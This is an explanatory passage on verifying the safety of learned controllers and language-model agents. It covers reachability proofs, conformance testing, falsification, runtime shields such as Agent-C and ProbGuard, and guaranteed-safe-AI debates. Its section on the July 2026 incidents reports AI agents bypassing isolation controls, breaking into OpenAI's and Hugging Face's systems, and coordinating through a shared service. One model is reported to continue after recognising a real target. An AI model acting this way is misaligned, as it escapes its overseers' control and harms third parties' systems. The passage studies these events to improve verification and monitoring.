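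One remedy is to treat the error as a disturbance, put a bound on it, and find the largest bound for which the proof still works. Over unlimited time the toy vehicle tolerates no constant drift at all. Suppose instead that it always moves $0.5d - 1$ metres, so that it reverses when it is closer than 2 metres. With a drift of up to $\bar w$ metres a second, $[2 - 2\bar w,\ 10]$ is then an invariant, because from its lower end the next distance is at least

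$$0.5\,(2 - 2\bar w) + 1 - \bar w = 2 - 2\bar w.$$

The reversing vehicle is therefore safe for every drift below 1 metre a second, ten times what the slope causes.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, measured this tolerance for a standard exercise called the mountain car. The car stands in a valley and is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. Its policy chooses full throttle left, full throttle right or no throttle. The disturbance adds a number between $-w$ and $w$ to the throttle, where full throttle counts as 1. They checked whether the car reaches the top from every start.

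The researchers divided the states into 341,523 cells, used a neural network verifier to list the actions possible in each, and computed which cells the car could enter next. The proof succeeded up to $w = 0.25$. They also ran 10,000 simulations in which the disturbance always opposed the throttle, and the car reached the top for every $w$ below 0.5. The true tolerance therefore seems to lie between 0.25 and about 0.5, and smaller cells might narrow that range.

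Another 10,000 simulations used random disturbances, whose size made no difference because the pushes cancelled out over time. A developer who had tested only with random disturbances would have found no limit. For single decisions, sampling 100 random states in each cell missed one of the 344,127 actions that the verifier ReluVal found, and took more than twice as long as ReluVal.

Their second example was VerticalCAS, the aircraft system that the ARCH competition later turned into a ten-second benchmark. The original analysis covered all 40 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and proved that no near collision occurs if the intruder flies level and the pilot responds to climb and descend advisories with an acceleration between $g/4$ and $g/3$. With accelerations up to $g/2$, the enclosure overlapped the unsafe set and the proof failed.

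The proof also failed when pilots could react up to three seconds late. The system tells an aircraft slightly below the intruder to descend, but the pilot keeps climbing and ends up above it. The system then changes its advice to climb, just as the pilot starts to descend. This cycle can repeat until the aircraft come too close. Forbidding more than one reversal restored the proof, so analysing the modelling error led to a better design.

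### Learning the model and its error

A tolerance is useful only if someone knows how large the real error can be. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a model of its environment from recorded transitions and uses it to find a policy. In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang (2020) trained a neural network as such a model, using part of the recorded transitions to predict how the state changes. They estimated a range for the error in each state variable from the network's errors on the remaining transitions. Their reachability analysis then allowed any error within these ranges at every moment.

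They tried this on a simulated ground robot and a simulated drone. In both cases the set of reachable states overlapped an obstacle, although training had penalised collisions. The added error alone could cause such an overlap, but for the ground robot they repeated the calculation with the true equations of motion and still found one. They then worked backwards from each obstacle to find the start states that could lead to it. None led to the first obstacle and only some led to the second, so an operator could still use the policy from the remaining start states.

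The method assumes that the error ranges hold at every state, but the records cover only visited states. Training can make this worse, because a policy optimised on a learned model may lead to states where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

### Testing whether a model fits the world

Engineers say that a model conforms to a real system if it allows for everything the system does. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three versions of this requirement:

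- Reachset conformance: at each time step, every possible measurement of the real system lies in the model's reachable set.
- Trace conformance: the model can reproduce every sequence of measurements as a whole.
- Simulation conformance: the model can also reproduce the sequence of states behind the measurements.

Suppose that in a model of the toy vehicle, the drift is constant during a run. From a standstill at 2 metres, the model allows distances from 1.9 to 2 metres after one second and from 1.8 to 2 metres after two. The real vehicle slides to 1.9 metres in the first second and stays there for the next. Both distances are within the model's ranges, but no constant drift produces this sequence, so for this run the model is reachset-conformant but not trace-conformant. Reachset conformance is enough to show that the vehicle avoids certain distances, but requirements that link different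 moments, such as "avoid the stairs until the door is open", generally need trace conformance.

The ConfID method keeps the given equations of motion and computes how much uncertainty to add to them. For a pendulum, it computes the widths of five uncertainty ranges: the errors in the starting angle, the starting speed and the torque, a disturbance, and the measurement noise. A linear program finds the widths that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still covering every recorded run. In the experiments, the "real" pendulum was also simulated, but it was 5% longer than the modelled one. ConfID keeps the modelled length and widens the uncertainty enough to cover the effect of the difference.

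Covering the recorded runs doesn't guarantee that the model covers the next one. If there are $m$ widths and $n$ independent recorded runs, the model covers at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of new runs with a confidence of at least

$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \binom{n}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}.$$

For the pendulum, 500 runs are enough to show 95% coverage with more than 99.9999% confidence. Showing 98% coverage at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. The guarantee weakens as the number of widths grows, so the researchers reduced the number of widths for data from an industrial robot arm from at least 24 to 7 or 13, depending on the type of conformance.

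For the toy vehicle, the only unknown width is the largest drift. Suppose engineers record 100 trips and never measure a drift above 0.06 metres a second. With $m = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the formula gives $1 - 0.97^{100}$, so they can be about 95% confident that the drift will exceed 0.06 on fewer than 3% of future trips. This uncertainty hardly matters for the reversing vehicle, because its proof holds for drifts more than 16 times as large.

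The formula was reliable in simulation. Lützow and colleagues repeated the pendulum experiment 2,400 times, and coverage fell below the level guaranteed with 99% confidence only five times, when up to 24 would have been acceptable. But each run lasted half a second, so a minute of operation contains 120 runs. If the model misses 5% of them, it will probably miss several every minute. The safety proof does not cover missed runs, though they are not necessarily dangerous.

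New runs must also come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, a condition that retraining the policy can break.

When a system has many parts, engineers can test each one separately. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) report a proof that reachset conformance still holds when conformant models are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. Five parts with four variants each then need 20 analyses instead of $4^5 = 1{,}024$. On a test bench for car brakes, they modelled a hydraulic unit from its inputs and outputs alone. When a supplier changes a part, engineers can immediately enlarge the uncertainty in its model and recalibrate it later with new measurements.

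They also expect guarantees from early design stages to remain valid without another verification on the final hardware. Their statistics don't justify this expectation, because if ten parts each have a model that misses 1% of cases, the combined model could miss up to 10%.

### When the agent misjudges its own state

An agent can also have a perfect model of its motion but misjudge its position. If the toy vehicle misreads its distance by up to half a metre, it may move when it should stand still, but it stops no closer than 1.5 metres. The interval $[1.5, 10]$ is an invariant, and a similar proof works for every error below 2 metres. The same vehicle tolerates no constant drift, so robustness to one kind of error does not imply robustness to another.

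Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, work backwards from the unsafe set. Let $l(s)$ be the distance of state $s$ from that set, with zero or negative values inside it. A version of their method for discrete steps starts with $V_0(s) = l(s)$ and repeats

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min\Big(l(s),\ \min_{e}\, V_k(s'_e)\Big),$$

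where $s'_e$ is the next state if the policy acts on the wrong estimate $s + e$. $V_k(s)$ is the closest the agent can come to the unsafe set within $k$ steps if every error is as harmful as the bounds allow. The agent can fail from exactly those states where this value is zero or less. For continuous motion, the repeated step becomes a partial differential equation, which the researchers solve on a grid.

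The first test involved an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A simple formula converts these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres from the centre line within 20 seconds.

The researchers measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator. They could verify the chosen start state with bounds containing 99.68% of these errors. When the bounds were widened to contain 99.7%, the aircraft could leave the runway, although other settings of the steering formula remained safe. One of the unsafe settings reacted so strongly to the estimated position that a wrong estimate drove the aircraft off the other side. Another relied so heavily on the estimated heading that the aircraft drifted away while appearing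 aligned.

The bounds contain 99.68% of the observed errors, so about one in 300 lies outside them. One such error need not lead to an unsafe state, since the proof assumes the worst permitted error at every moment and real errors are usually smaller. But a shadow or a wet runway could cause a series of large errors. The margin between the safe and unsafe verdicts is also so thin that error in the grid calculation might affect the verdict.

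The second test used a rover inspired by a NASA concept for driving on the Moon at night. The rover estimates its position from camera images, and in the dark the possible error grows every second by 10 centimetres in each direction and 0.02 radians in heading. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses energy. The verifier α,β-CROWN took about 30 minutes to bound the actions of a neural network that imitates a planning algorithm, and the backward calculation took another 20 seconds. The researchers used the result to derive how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and a rule for switching on the headlights in time.

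They compared the backward calculation with random simulation for the original planning algorithm. They simulated 10,000 runs from every grid state, with random errors. The estimates settled after about a thousand runs, but the simulations still missed many of the unsafe states. A stable estimate can therefore be wrong, because more random samples add little when the dangerous errors have to occur in a particular order.

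Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that computes with star sets and zonotopes, on a simpler rover task with a network controller. NNV's sets of possibly unsafe states were 1.9 times as large as theirs for half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor. Their method's advantage is limited to systems with few variables, because each added variable multiplies the number of grid points.

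### Cameras and memory

The taxiing study treats the camera and the network as a source of bounded errors in the state estimate, which avoids the need to model the images. The researchers say this loses no generality, since one can always choose bounds large enough to cover every error in actual use. Such bounds exist, but one cannot determine from a test set how large they must be.

A policy trained directly from pixels to actions does not produce a state estimate whose error could be measured. A verifier can still analyse such a policy together with a network that generates its input images, as in the taxiing benchmark of the neural network competition, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce images with snow, for example, the proof does not cover snowy conditions.

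If a policy has memory, the verifier must include that memory in the state. Suppose the toy vehicle acts on the average of its current and previous distance readings. At 2.75 metres, it moves 0.94 metres if it was 5 metres away a second earlier, but 0.375 metres if it was already at 2.75. Its current distance alone does not determine its next move, so the verifier has to enclose pairs of current and previous distances. The initial set must also specify what the memory contains at the start. A recurrent neural network, which passes a list of numbers from one decision to the next, may add dozens or hundreds of variables to the state.

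A related problem shows how much work this adds. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) analyses controllers that improve a short plan by gradient descent before every action. It adds the planned actions to the state, which gives a simulated quadrotor eight digital variables besides its six physical ones. Five seconds of flight contain 50 decisions with five improvement steps each, so the analysis has to carry the enclosure through 250 digital steps as well as the motion. These controllers discard their plan and start from zero at each decision. A policy with real memory carries that memory from one decision to the next, so errors in its enclosure could keep accumulating.

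### Searching for failures

To use falsification, we only have to be able to run the agent; we don't need equations that a verifier can analyse. Manganaris and colleagues explain that falsification therefore scales better to realistic systems and assumes much less about the network and the model. It can find a start state from which the agent fails without covering every start state.

Most methods score each run by how close it came to the unsafe set, then search for conditions that lower the score. For the sloping floor, the conditions are the start distance and the drift in each second, and the score is the smallest distance to the obstacle. If the drift is random, with every value from 0 to 0.1 equally likely each second, fewer than one run in ten million collides within 30 seconds, because the drift averages only half its maximum. An optimiser finds the collision in a few runs. Raising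 the drift in any second can only bring the vehicle closer, so the optimiser soon raises the drift to its maximum in every second.

The path to failure is rarely this smooth for real agents, so researchers use more elaborate searches. The cross-entropy method samples many scenarios, keeps the worst few, samples new ones similar to those and repeats. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next scenario, which helps when each simulation is slow. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) uses evolutionary algorithms, which vary and recombine promising test runs, and a learned predictor of which runs will fail.

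Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure. It trains a second agent by reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances $w_t$ so as to maximise

$$\sum_t \log p(w_t) \quad \text{subject to the run entering the unsafe set},$$

where $p(w_t)$ is the probability (or probability density) of a disturbance. In practice, the second agent gets a penalty for improbable disturbances and a larger one for runs that end safely. Without the first penalty, it might produce a crash that requires five sensors to fail at once, which tells the developers little about ordinary use. But the result depends on the assumed probabilities, and the search may stop at a failure that is not the most probable one.

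Developers can also use the failures for training. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), a search finds scenarios in which a learned ship controller violates requirements written in signal temporal logic, and training continues with these scenarios included. Earlier researchers had done the same with the cross-entropy method for a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control, and reported safer policies that generalised better. Such training needs a separate check afterwards, because if the same search finds no more violations, the policy may be safe or may have learned to handle only the scenarios that this search tends to produce.

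### What a series of clean test runs proves

Random tests are poor at finding rare failures, but unlike a failed search they give a numerical bound. The calculation is the one behind RF-ProVe's test of its boxes. If an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. If all of them did succeed, we can reject every value of $p$ that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. The limit is

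$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For example, the bound is 0.6% after 500 runs. Showing that the rate is below one in a million requires about 3 million runs without a failure, which would take a single robot almost two years at 20 seconds per run. If one run fails, the required number rises to about 4.7 million.

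The bound holds only for the policy and conditions tested. The runs must be independent and resemble actual use, and someone has to notice every failure. Repeated attempts also weaken the bound. Suppose the true failure rate is $3/n$, and after each series of $n$ runs that contains a failure, a developer makes a change that has no effect and starts again. Each series has a 5% chance of having no failures, so the chance of getting such a series within 14 attempts is above 50%.

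The same limit applies to a proof whose disturbance bound comes only from measurements. For a single width, the formula for conformance is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$, the same calculation as above with the rate written as $\varepsilon$. Without knowledge from physics or a wide margin, it takes 3 million recorded trips to show that the drift exceeds the largest measured value on fewer than one trip in a million.

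### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Rare-event sampling makes failures more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate for this. For the vehicle on ice, ordinary simulation needs about 100,000 runs to estimate the 1 in 1,024 risk of a collision with a standard error of 10% of that risk.

Importance sampling, one of the standard methods, simulates more slippery ice instead. If the vehicle slides with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3, every run eventually hits the obstacle 10 metres away. A run with $k$ moves away from it has $k + 10$ slides towards it. To correct for the altered ice, one multiplies each collision by the ratio of the run's probabilities on the two surfaces:

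$$\frac{(2/3)^k\,(1/3)^{k+10}}{(1/3)^k\,(2/3)^{k+10}} = \frac{1}{2^{10}} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}.$$

The ratio is the same for all runs, so a single run gives the exact answer. This works only because 2/3 is the ideal choice. With a less suitable choice, the ratios differ from run to run, and the estimate needs more runs.

Another method, splitting, divides the path to failure into stages. At each stage, the vehicle has a 1 in 2 chance of ever getting one metre closer, and it collides if it completes ten stages. A thousand runs for each stage, 10,000 in total, give the same 10% standard error. Splitting requires a simulator that can restart from intermediate states and a measure of how close a run is to failure.

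Both methods assume that the simulator's probabilities are right. If the real ice is more slippery than the simulated ice, more runs will not correct the estimate. Importance sampling also has to cover every way of failing. If the altered simulation never produces a particular sensor fault, the estimate leaves out the crashes caused by that fault, with no sign that anything is missing.

### Proofs or tests

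Advocates of proof object that tests miss rare failures. Julian and Kochenderfer argue that critical systems must rule out even improbable failures, which requires firm bounds on the disturbances. Their random simulations showed no effect from disturbances of any size. The lunar rover simulations support their argument. Zolfagharian, who develops testing methods, also concedes that no such method is guaranteed to find every violation.

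Advocates of testing reply that proofs often concern models too simple to matter. According to the abstract of *RAVE*, a 2023 method for verifying learned policies, existing techniques need a known transition function and a policy that never acts at random, both of which may be missing in real environments. Methods for random policies, including those based on interval models, partly address the second requirement, but the need for a known transition function is harder to address. Most closed-loop proofs so far concern systems with at most a dozen variables and exact equations, which describe a quadrotor in still air better than a robot in a crowded kitchen.

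The objection that the model may be wrong also applies to much testing, because most tests run in simulators. A simulator can include images, friction and other details that no verifier can handle, but if it leaves out the slope, millions of simulated runs will miss the collision, just as the proof did. Only real-world tests avoid this problem, and they are the slowest and most dangerous.

Real runs are more informative if engineers compare them with the model instead of only counting collisions. On the sloping floor, a 24-second run from 8 metres ends without a collision, but it can reveal an error in the model within the first second, when the model predicts that the vehicle will be 5 metres from the obstacle and it is 4.9 metres away. Once the model includes this drift, a reachability analysis over 25 steps finds a collision that nobody has yet observed. But if engineers record runs only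 where the floor is level, and it slopes only in the next corridor, neither the tests nor the corrected model will include the drift.

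## Agents that act in software

Many agents now act in software. Most are language models, which are neural networks that continue a given text, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. These agents answer customers, edit files or write code by calling tools, which are ordinary programs that an agent runs by writing the tool's name and inputs.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the closed loop into three parts: a language model, a runtime and a tool runner. The language model generates new text from the text so far. The runtime searches the new text for a tool call, and the tool runner executes any call it finds. The call may change the tool state, which is the stored values of all the tools. The runtime then adds the call and its output to the text, and the next round begins.

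The state consists of the text history and everything the tools can read or change, such as files, accounts, permissions and network connections. The initial set contains every request that can open a session, including requests from users who lie. The unsafe set might contain states where a customer database is gone or the agent has entered another company's system. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) puts the horizon of a typical task at tens to hundreds of steps.

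### Why bounds on the network do not carry over

Size is one of the obstacles to verifying a large language model. The controllers in the ARCH competition have at most about a thousand units, while a large language model has billions of weights.

Language models rely on attention, which computes how relevant each earlier word is and averages the words using these relevances as weights. Both the weights and the averaged quantities depend on the input, so the network multiplies one uncertain number by another. A verifier can make a ReLU network linear by fixing whether each unit is active or inactive, but splitting the input region never makes a product of two uncertain numbers linear. The verifier can bound these products, but the errors in the bounds accumulate from layer to layer.

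The input is also hard to enclose. The values within 0.01 of a sensor reading form a small box, but there is no equivalent box around a sentence. "Delete the draft" and "delete the drive" differ by three letters and have very different consequences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible messages made of 20 such units. The history also grows with every step, and so does the number of variables in the state.

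Most language models pick each word at random from a distribution that gives every word in the vocabulary a probability above zero. Unless the software cuts off improbable words, every tool call has some chance of appearing, including one that deletes the database, whatever the model's weights are.

Finally, some tools let the agent run any program in a single call. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever delete a certain file. This follows from the same kind of argument used to prove that safety is undecidable for ReLU networks over unlimited time.

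### Three tools and a leak

Engineers can still verify the tools and permissions around the language model by building a finite model of them in which the agent may choose any permitted action at any moment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes such models. Their states record, for example, whether the user has logged in or private data is exposed, and the language model is represented as a "non-deterministic oracle", a component that may give any answer. A "safe" verdict then holds for every policy, so it remains valid after retraining, unlike a proof about particular weights.

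Suppose a shop's assistant has three tools. The model needs three yes/no facts: whether the session's text contains private data ($h$), whether a shared notebook does ($n$), and whether private data may have left the shop ($u$). All three start at 0, and every state with $u = 1$ is unsafe. The tools work as follows:

- Read opens a customer's file, so $h$ becomes 1.
- Email sends a message to any address. If $h = 1$, the message may contain private data, so $u$ becomes 1.
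- Notebook saves the session's text and shows what earlier sessions saved. If $h$ or $n$ was 1, both become 1.

A new session starts with an empty text, which resets $h$ to 0.

Without Email, nothing can change $u$. Without Read, $h$ and $n$ stay at 0, so every email is harmless. Either permission is therefore safe without the other. If the assistant has both, the run "Read, Email" reaches the unsafe set in two steps. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that support military staff, attributes most violations to such combinations and explains that safeguards checking one event at a time miss them.

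Forbidding Email after Read in the same session would fix this for an assistant with only those two tools, but not for one that also has a notebook. That assistant can read a file, save it in the notebook, and in the next session open the notebook and send an email. Neither session contains both Read and Email, so the rule allows it. If the model left out $n$, a verifier would wrongly find the rule safe.

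A better rule blocks Email whenever $h = 1$. The set of states with $u = 0$ is then invariant, because only Email can change $u$, and only when $h = 1$. This rule tracks the data rather than the order of the calls. The military framework also separates the two, with one monitor for where data is and another for the order of events.

The rule also makes the assistant less useful, because it blocks emails that send customers their own data. The model doesn't record whose data the text contains or who will receive it, so every such email has to count as a leak. Recording more facts would make the result more precise but the model larger. With 20 yes/no facts, the model has about a million states, and with 40 it has about a trillion.

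### Checking tool calls against temporal rules

A program can act as a kind of shield by enforcing such rules while the agent runs. Kamath and colleagues built one called Agent-C, for which developers write rules about the order of tool calls and the tool state. For example, a rule can require that before an agent opens a customer's order, it has successfully looked up the user by email and the order belongs to that user.

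Agent-C translates the rules into logic. Each time the language model proposes a call, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied) checks whether adding the call to the record of earlier calls would break a rule. If it would, the model has to write another call, up to a limited number of attempts.

The safety argument is an induction, like those for invariants. The empty record of calls breaks no rule, and Agent-C executes a call only if adding it to the record would break none either. The agent therefore never breaks a rule, and the argument requires no analysis of the network.

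Kamath's group tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Agent-C raised the share of cases in which the model conformed to the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed without a violation also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Smaller open models averaged 37.8% conformance without a safeguard, 73.8% and 82.3% with two earlier safeguards, and 100% with Agent-C.

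The 100% confirms that the program blocks every call that breaks a rule, as designed. Whether the agent is safe depends on the rules. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card that paid for the order. Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, against its instructions, and Agent-C blocked the refund. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The formal rule, which Kamath and colleagues describe as a faithful translation, accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". As printed, it would allow a refund to someone else's gift card unless the refund tool itself rejects it.

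The proof also covers only actions that pass through the checker. If a permitted tool runs code, a single approved call can trigger many actions that never appear in the record.

### Learning a model from recorded runs

One can derive a model from traces, the recorded steps of earlier runs, instead of writing it by hand. *Automata from Agent Traces* does this for agents that use between 6 and 42 kinds of step. On a customer service benchmark, a single finite-state machine reproduced the traces of four language models. This suggests that the tools and tasks determine the order of steps more than the language model does. But reproducing traces is weak evidence on its own, because a machine that allowed every order of steps would also reproduce them all. A machine that fits the traces closely may also leave out behavior that the agents are capable of but that earlier runs did not record.

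In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) learn a Markov chain from recorded runs and use it to predict danger. Each state is a combination of yes/no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and they estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often the runs move from one state to another. In their example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of 16.85%. During a run, ProbGuard computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

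Plain counting gives probability zero to any transition that the traces do not contain, as the sepsis model did with rare outcomes. ProbGuard therefore adds a small constant to the count of every transition that its users consider possible. If the traces contain 20 steps from a state with four possible transitions, a constant of 1 gives a transition that never occurred a probability of 1/24, or 4.2%, and a constant of 0.1 gives it 0.5%. Either estimate is safer than zero, but it reflects the choice of constant rather than the evidence.

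Asking household agents to reconsider reduced their unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and they still completed 80.4% of the tasks they had completed before. Stopping them instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but they completed fewer tasks. In simulated driving, warnings came up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, with no false alarms. Neither the household test nor the driving test involved files or accounts.

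*SafetyDrift* (2026) uses direct formulas for a similar chain. Each check takes less than a microsecond, compared with 5 to 28 milliseconds for an earlier version of ProbGuard. It also reports that the point after which a violation is hard to avoid depends on the type of task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests whether chains fit the traces. For all seven agent frameworks, the times to success in the chain and in the traces did not differ significantly. However, a test with too few runs can miss a real difference, and times to success reveal little about rare unsafe runs.

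A learned chain describes an agent under the conditions in which its runs were recorded. The probabilities can change if the agent gets a new tool or a different language model, or if a user looks for weaknesses. The chain also cannot represent a danger that none of the yes/no facts describes.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, two developers discovered that their agents had entered outside systems during tests of hacking skills. Both developers had assumed that the test environments were isolated.

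According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were also meant to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. These figures are approximate because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent just six days at OpenAI and used AI agents for much of the analysis, which it says are often unreliable.

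The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs had reached the real systems of three organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the access open.

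In verification terms, the environment model lacked a transition in both cases. If a model contains no connection between the test machine and the internet, the agent can never enter an outside system in that model, whatever its policy. A proof of this would be correct for the model but would not apply to the real machine. In Anthropic's case the connection already existed, and a check of the actual network would have found it. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws, so reading the configuration would not have been enough. The agents could leave text for one another through a shared service intended for another purpose, much like the shop's notebook.

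A more cautious model can allow for unknown flaws by assuming that the agent may take over components it can contact. OpenAI has since built controls intended to keep a single compromised component from opening a route to the internet. A verifier could check this by giving the agent control of each component in turn. But the July agents combined several flaws, so a proof that allowed for only one compromised component would not have covered what they did. If the model lets the agent take over every component it can contact, any connected system becomes reachable. To get a useful "safe" verdict from that model, engineers must show that certain components have no flaws that would let the agent take them over.

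Ordinary testing could easily have missed Anthropic's six incidents. A reviewer who picked 10,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had a 64% chance of seeing none of them.

The incidents also show that a safety verdict applies to the whole closed loop, including the agent's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its public product. A test may therefore overstate the risk in the product if it omits those safeguards, or understate the risk in the laboratory if it includes them.

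Anthropic's models were also wrong about their environment, and mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. One model continued after recognising that a target was real, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. A verifier that assumes the agent may take any permitted action does not need to predict such reactions, but it needs a correct list of what the agent can reach.

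### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this kind of proof to AI systems in general, including ones far more capable than today's. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
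- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The proof may establish that a violation is impossible or bound its probability. Where neither is feasible, an estimate that approaches a valid bound as computing time increases is also acceptable. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and should, where feasible, allow for more behaviour than can occur.

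Their case rests on the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A malicious developer could hide a trigger that is computationally infeasible to find, and a system that recognises tests might behave well only during them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using theory, though bridge engineers rely on estimated loads and safety margins rather than proofs that a bridge will never fall.

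Critics object mainly to the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Another critic points to the Perseverance Mars mission, where engineers verified the landing computer's software but had no proof that the craft would land safely.

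*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which requires neither the exact temperature nor complete knowledge of the initial state. A monitor can compare predictions with observations and switch to a simpler backup system if they diverge. The verifier can also work with short horizons, proving at each step only that the backup could still take over safely. The reply adds that other approaches to AI safety also depend on assumptions about the world but often leave them unstated.

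The main question is whether a world model can be broad enough to be accurate and still narrow enough to allow a safety proof. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this hope "risible" and adds that a monitor would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The objection to monitors is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor checks the model. The doubt about finding a suitable model is harder to answer. A robot in a narrow corridor was unsafe under every policy once the model let a person walk into it. For an agent with internet access, a model that allows for every reaction of every person and computer would permit almost any outcome.

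A backup also helps only if it takes over before the damage is done. For example, nobody can recall an email containing private data once it has been sent. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in if they had been running.

The objection is weaker for software, because engineers write the environment themselves and can change it to match the model. Research funding has moved toward software. Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), he said the agency had stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning track. The programme's other main track, which had aimed at controllers for physical systems, now also covers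 software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity as the main application and Dalrymple as technical adviser.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes a free toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to write software and prove it correct. ARIA is paying researchers to test the hypothesis that this would make strong cyber defence practical on a large scale. If the approach succeeds, verified isolation software could remove the kind of flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. Such software would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents unless someone had also checked the network configuration, because the agents there used a connection that was already open.

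## What safe reinforcement learning guarantees about reachability

Safe reinforcement learning builds safety into training instead of checking the agent afterwards. Usually the agent receives a reward for its task and a cost for entering dangerous states, and training has to keep the cost down. Researchers may report that the agent satisfies its safety constraint, but under the most common constraint it can still reach an unsafe state.

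### Four meanings of "safe"

Let the cost $c(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Researchers use "safe" for at least four requirements:

- Limited expected cost: the average of $\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t)$ over all runs is at most some limit $\chi$.
- Limited probability: the probability that a run ever enters the unsafe set is at most $\delta$.
- State-wise constraint: with probability 1, a run from a randomly drawn start state is safe at every step.
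- Unreachability: no run from any state in the initial set enters the unsafe set.

Suppose that under one policy, a delivery robot spends exactly one step in the unsafe set on every run. Under a second policy, it avoids the unsafe set in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 100 steps there in the other. With no discounting and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, both policies have an average cost of 1 per run, so both meet an expected-cost limit of 1. Only the second meets a 5% limit on the probability of entering the unsafe set, and neither meets the other two requirements.

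The state-wise constraint is almost the same as unreachability, except that it ignores runs and start states with probability zero, which a verifier has to cover. A larger difference is that in the learning literature a state-wise constraint is usually a training goal, and the finished policy may not satisfy it.

Limits on expected cost can be loose. On the speed-limit tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, a common set of benchmarks, *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) counts a method as within budget if its agents break the limit in at most 25 steps per episode on average, so an agent can meet the budget and still break the speed limit in every episode.

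### Constrained MDPs and Lagrangian training

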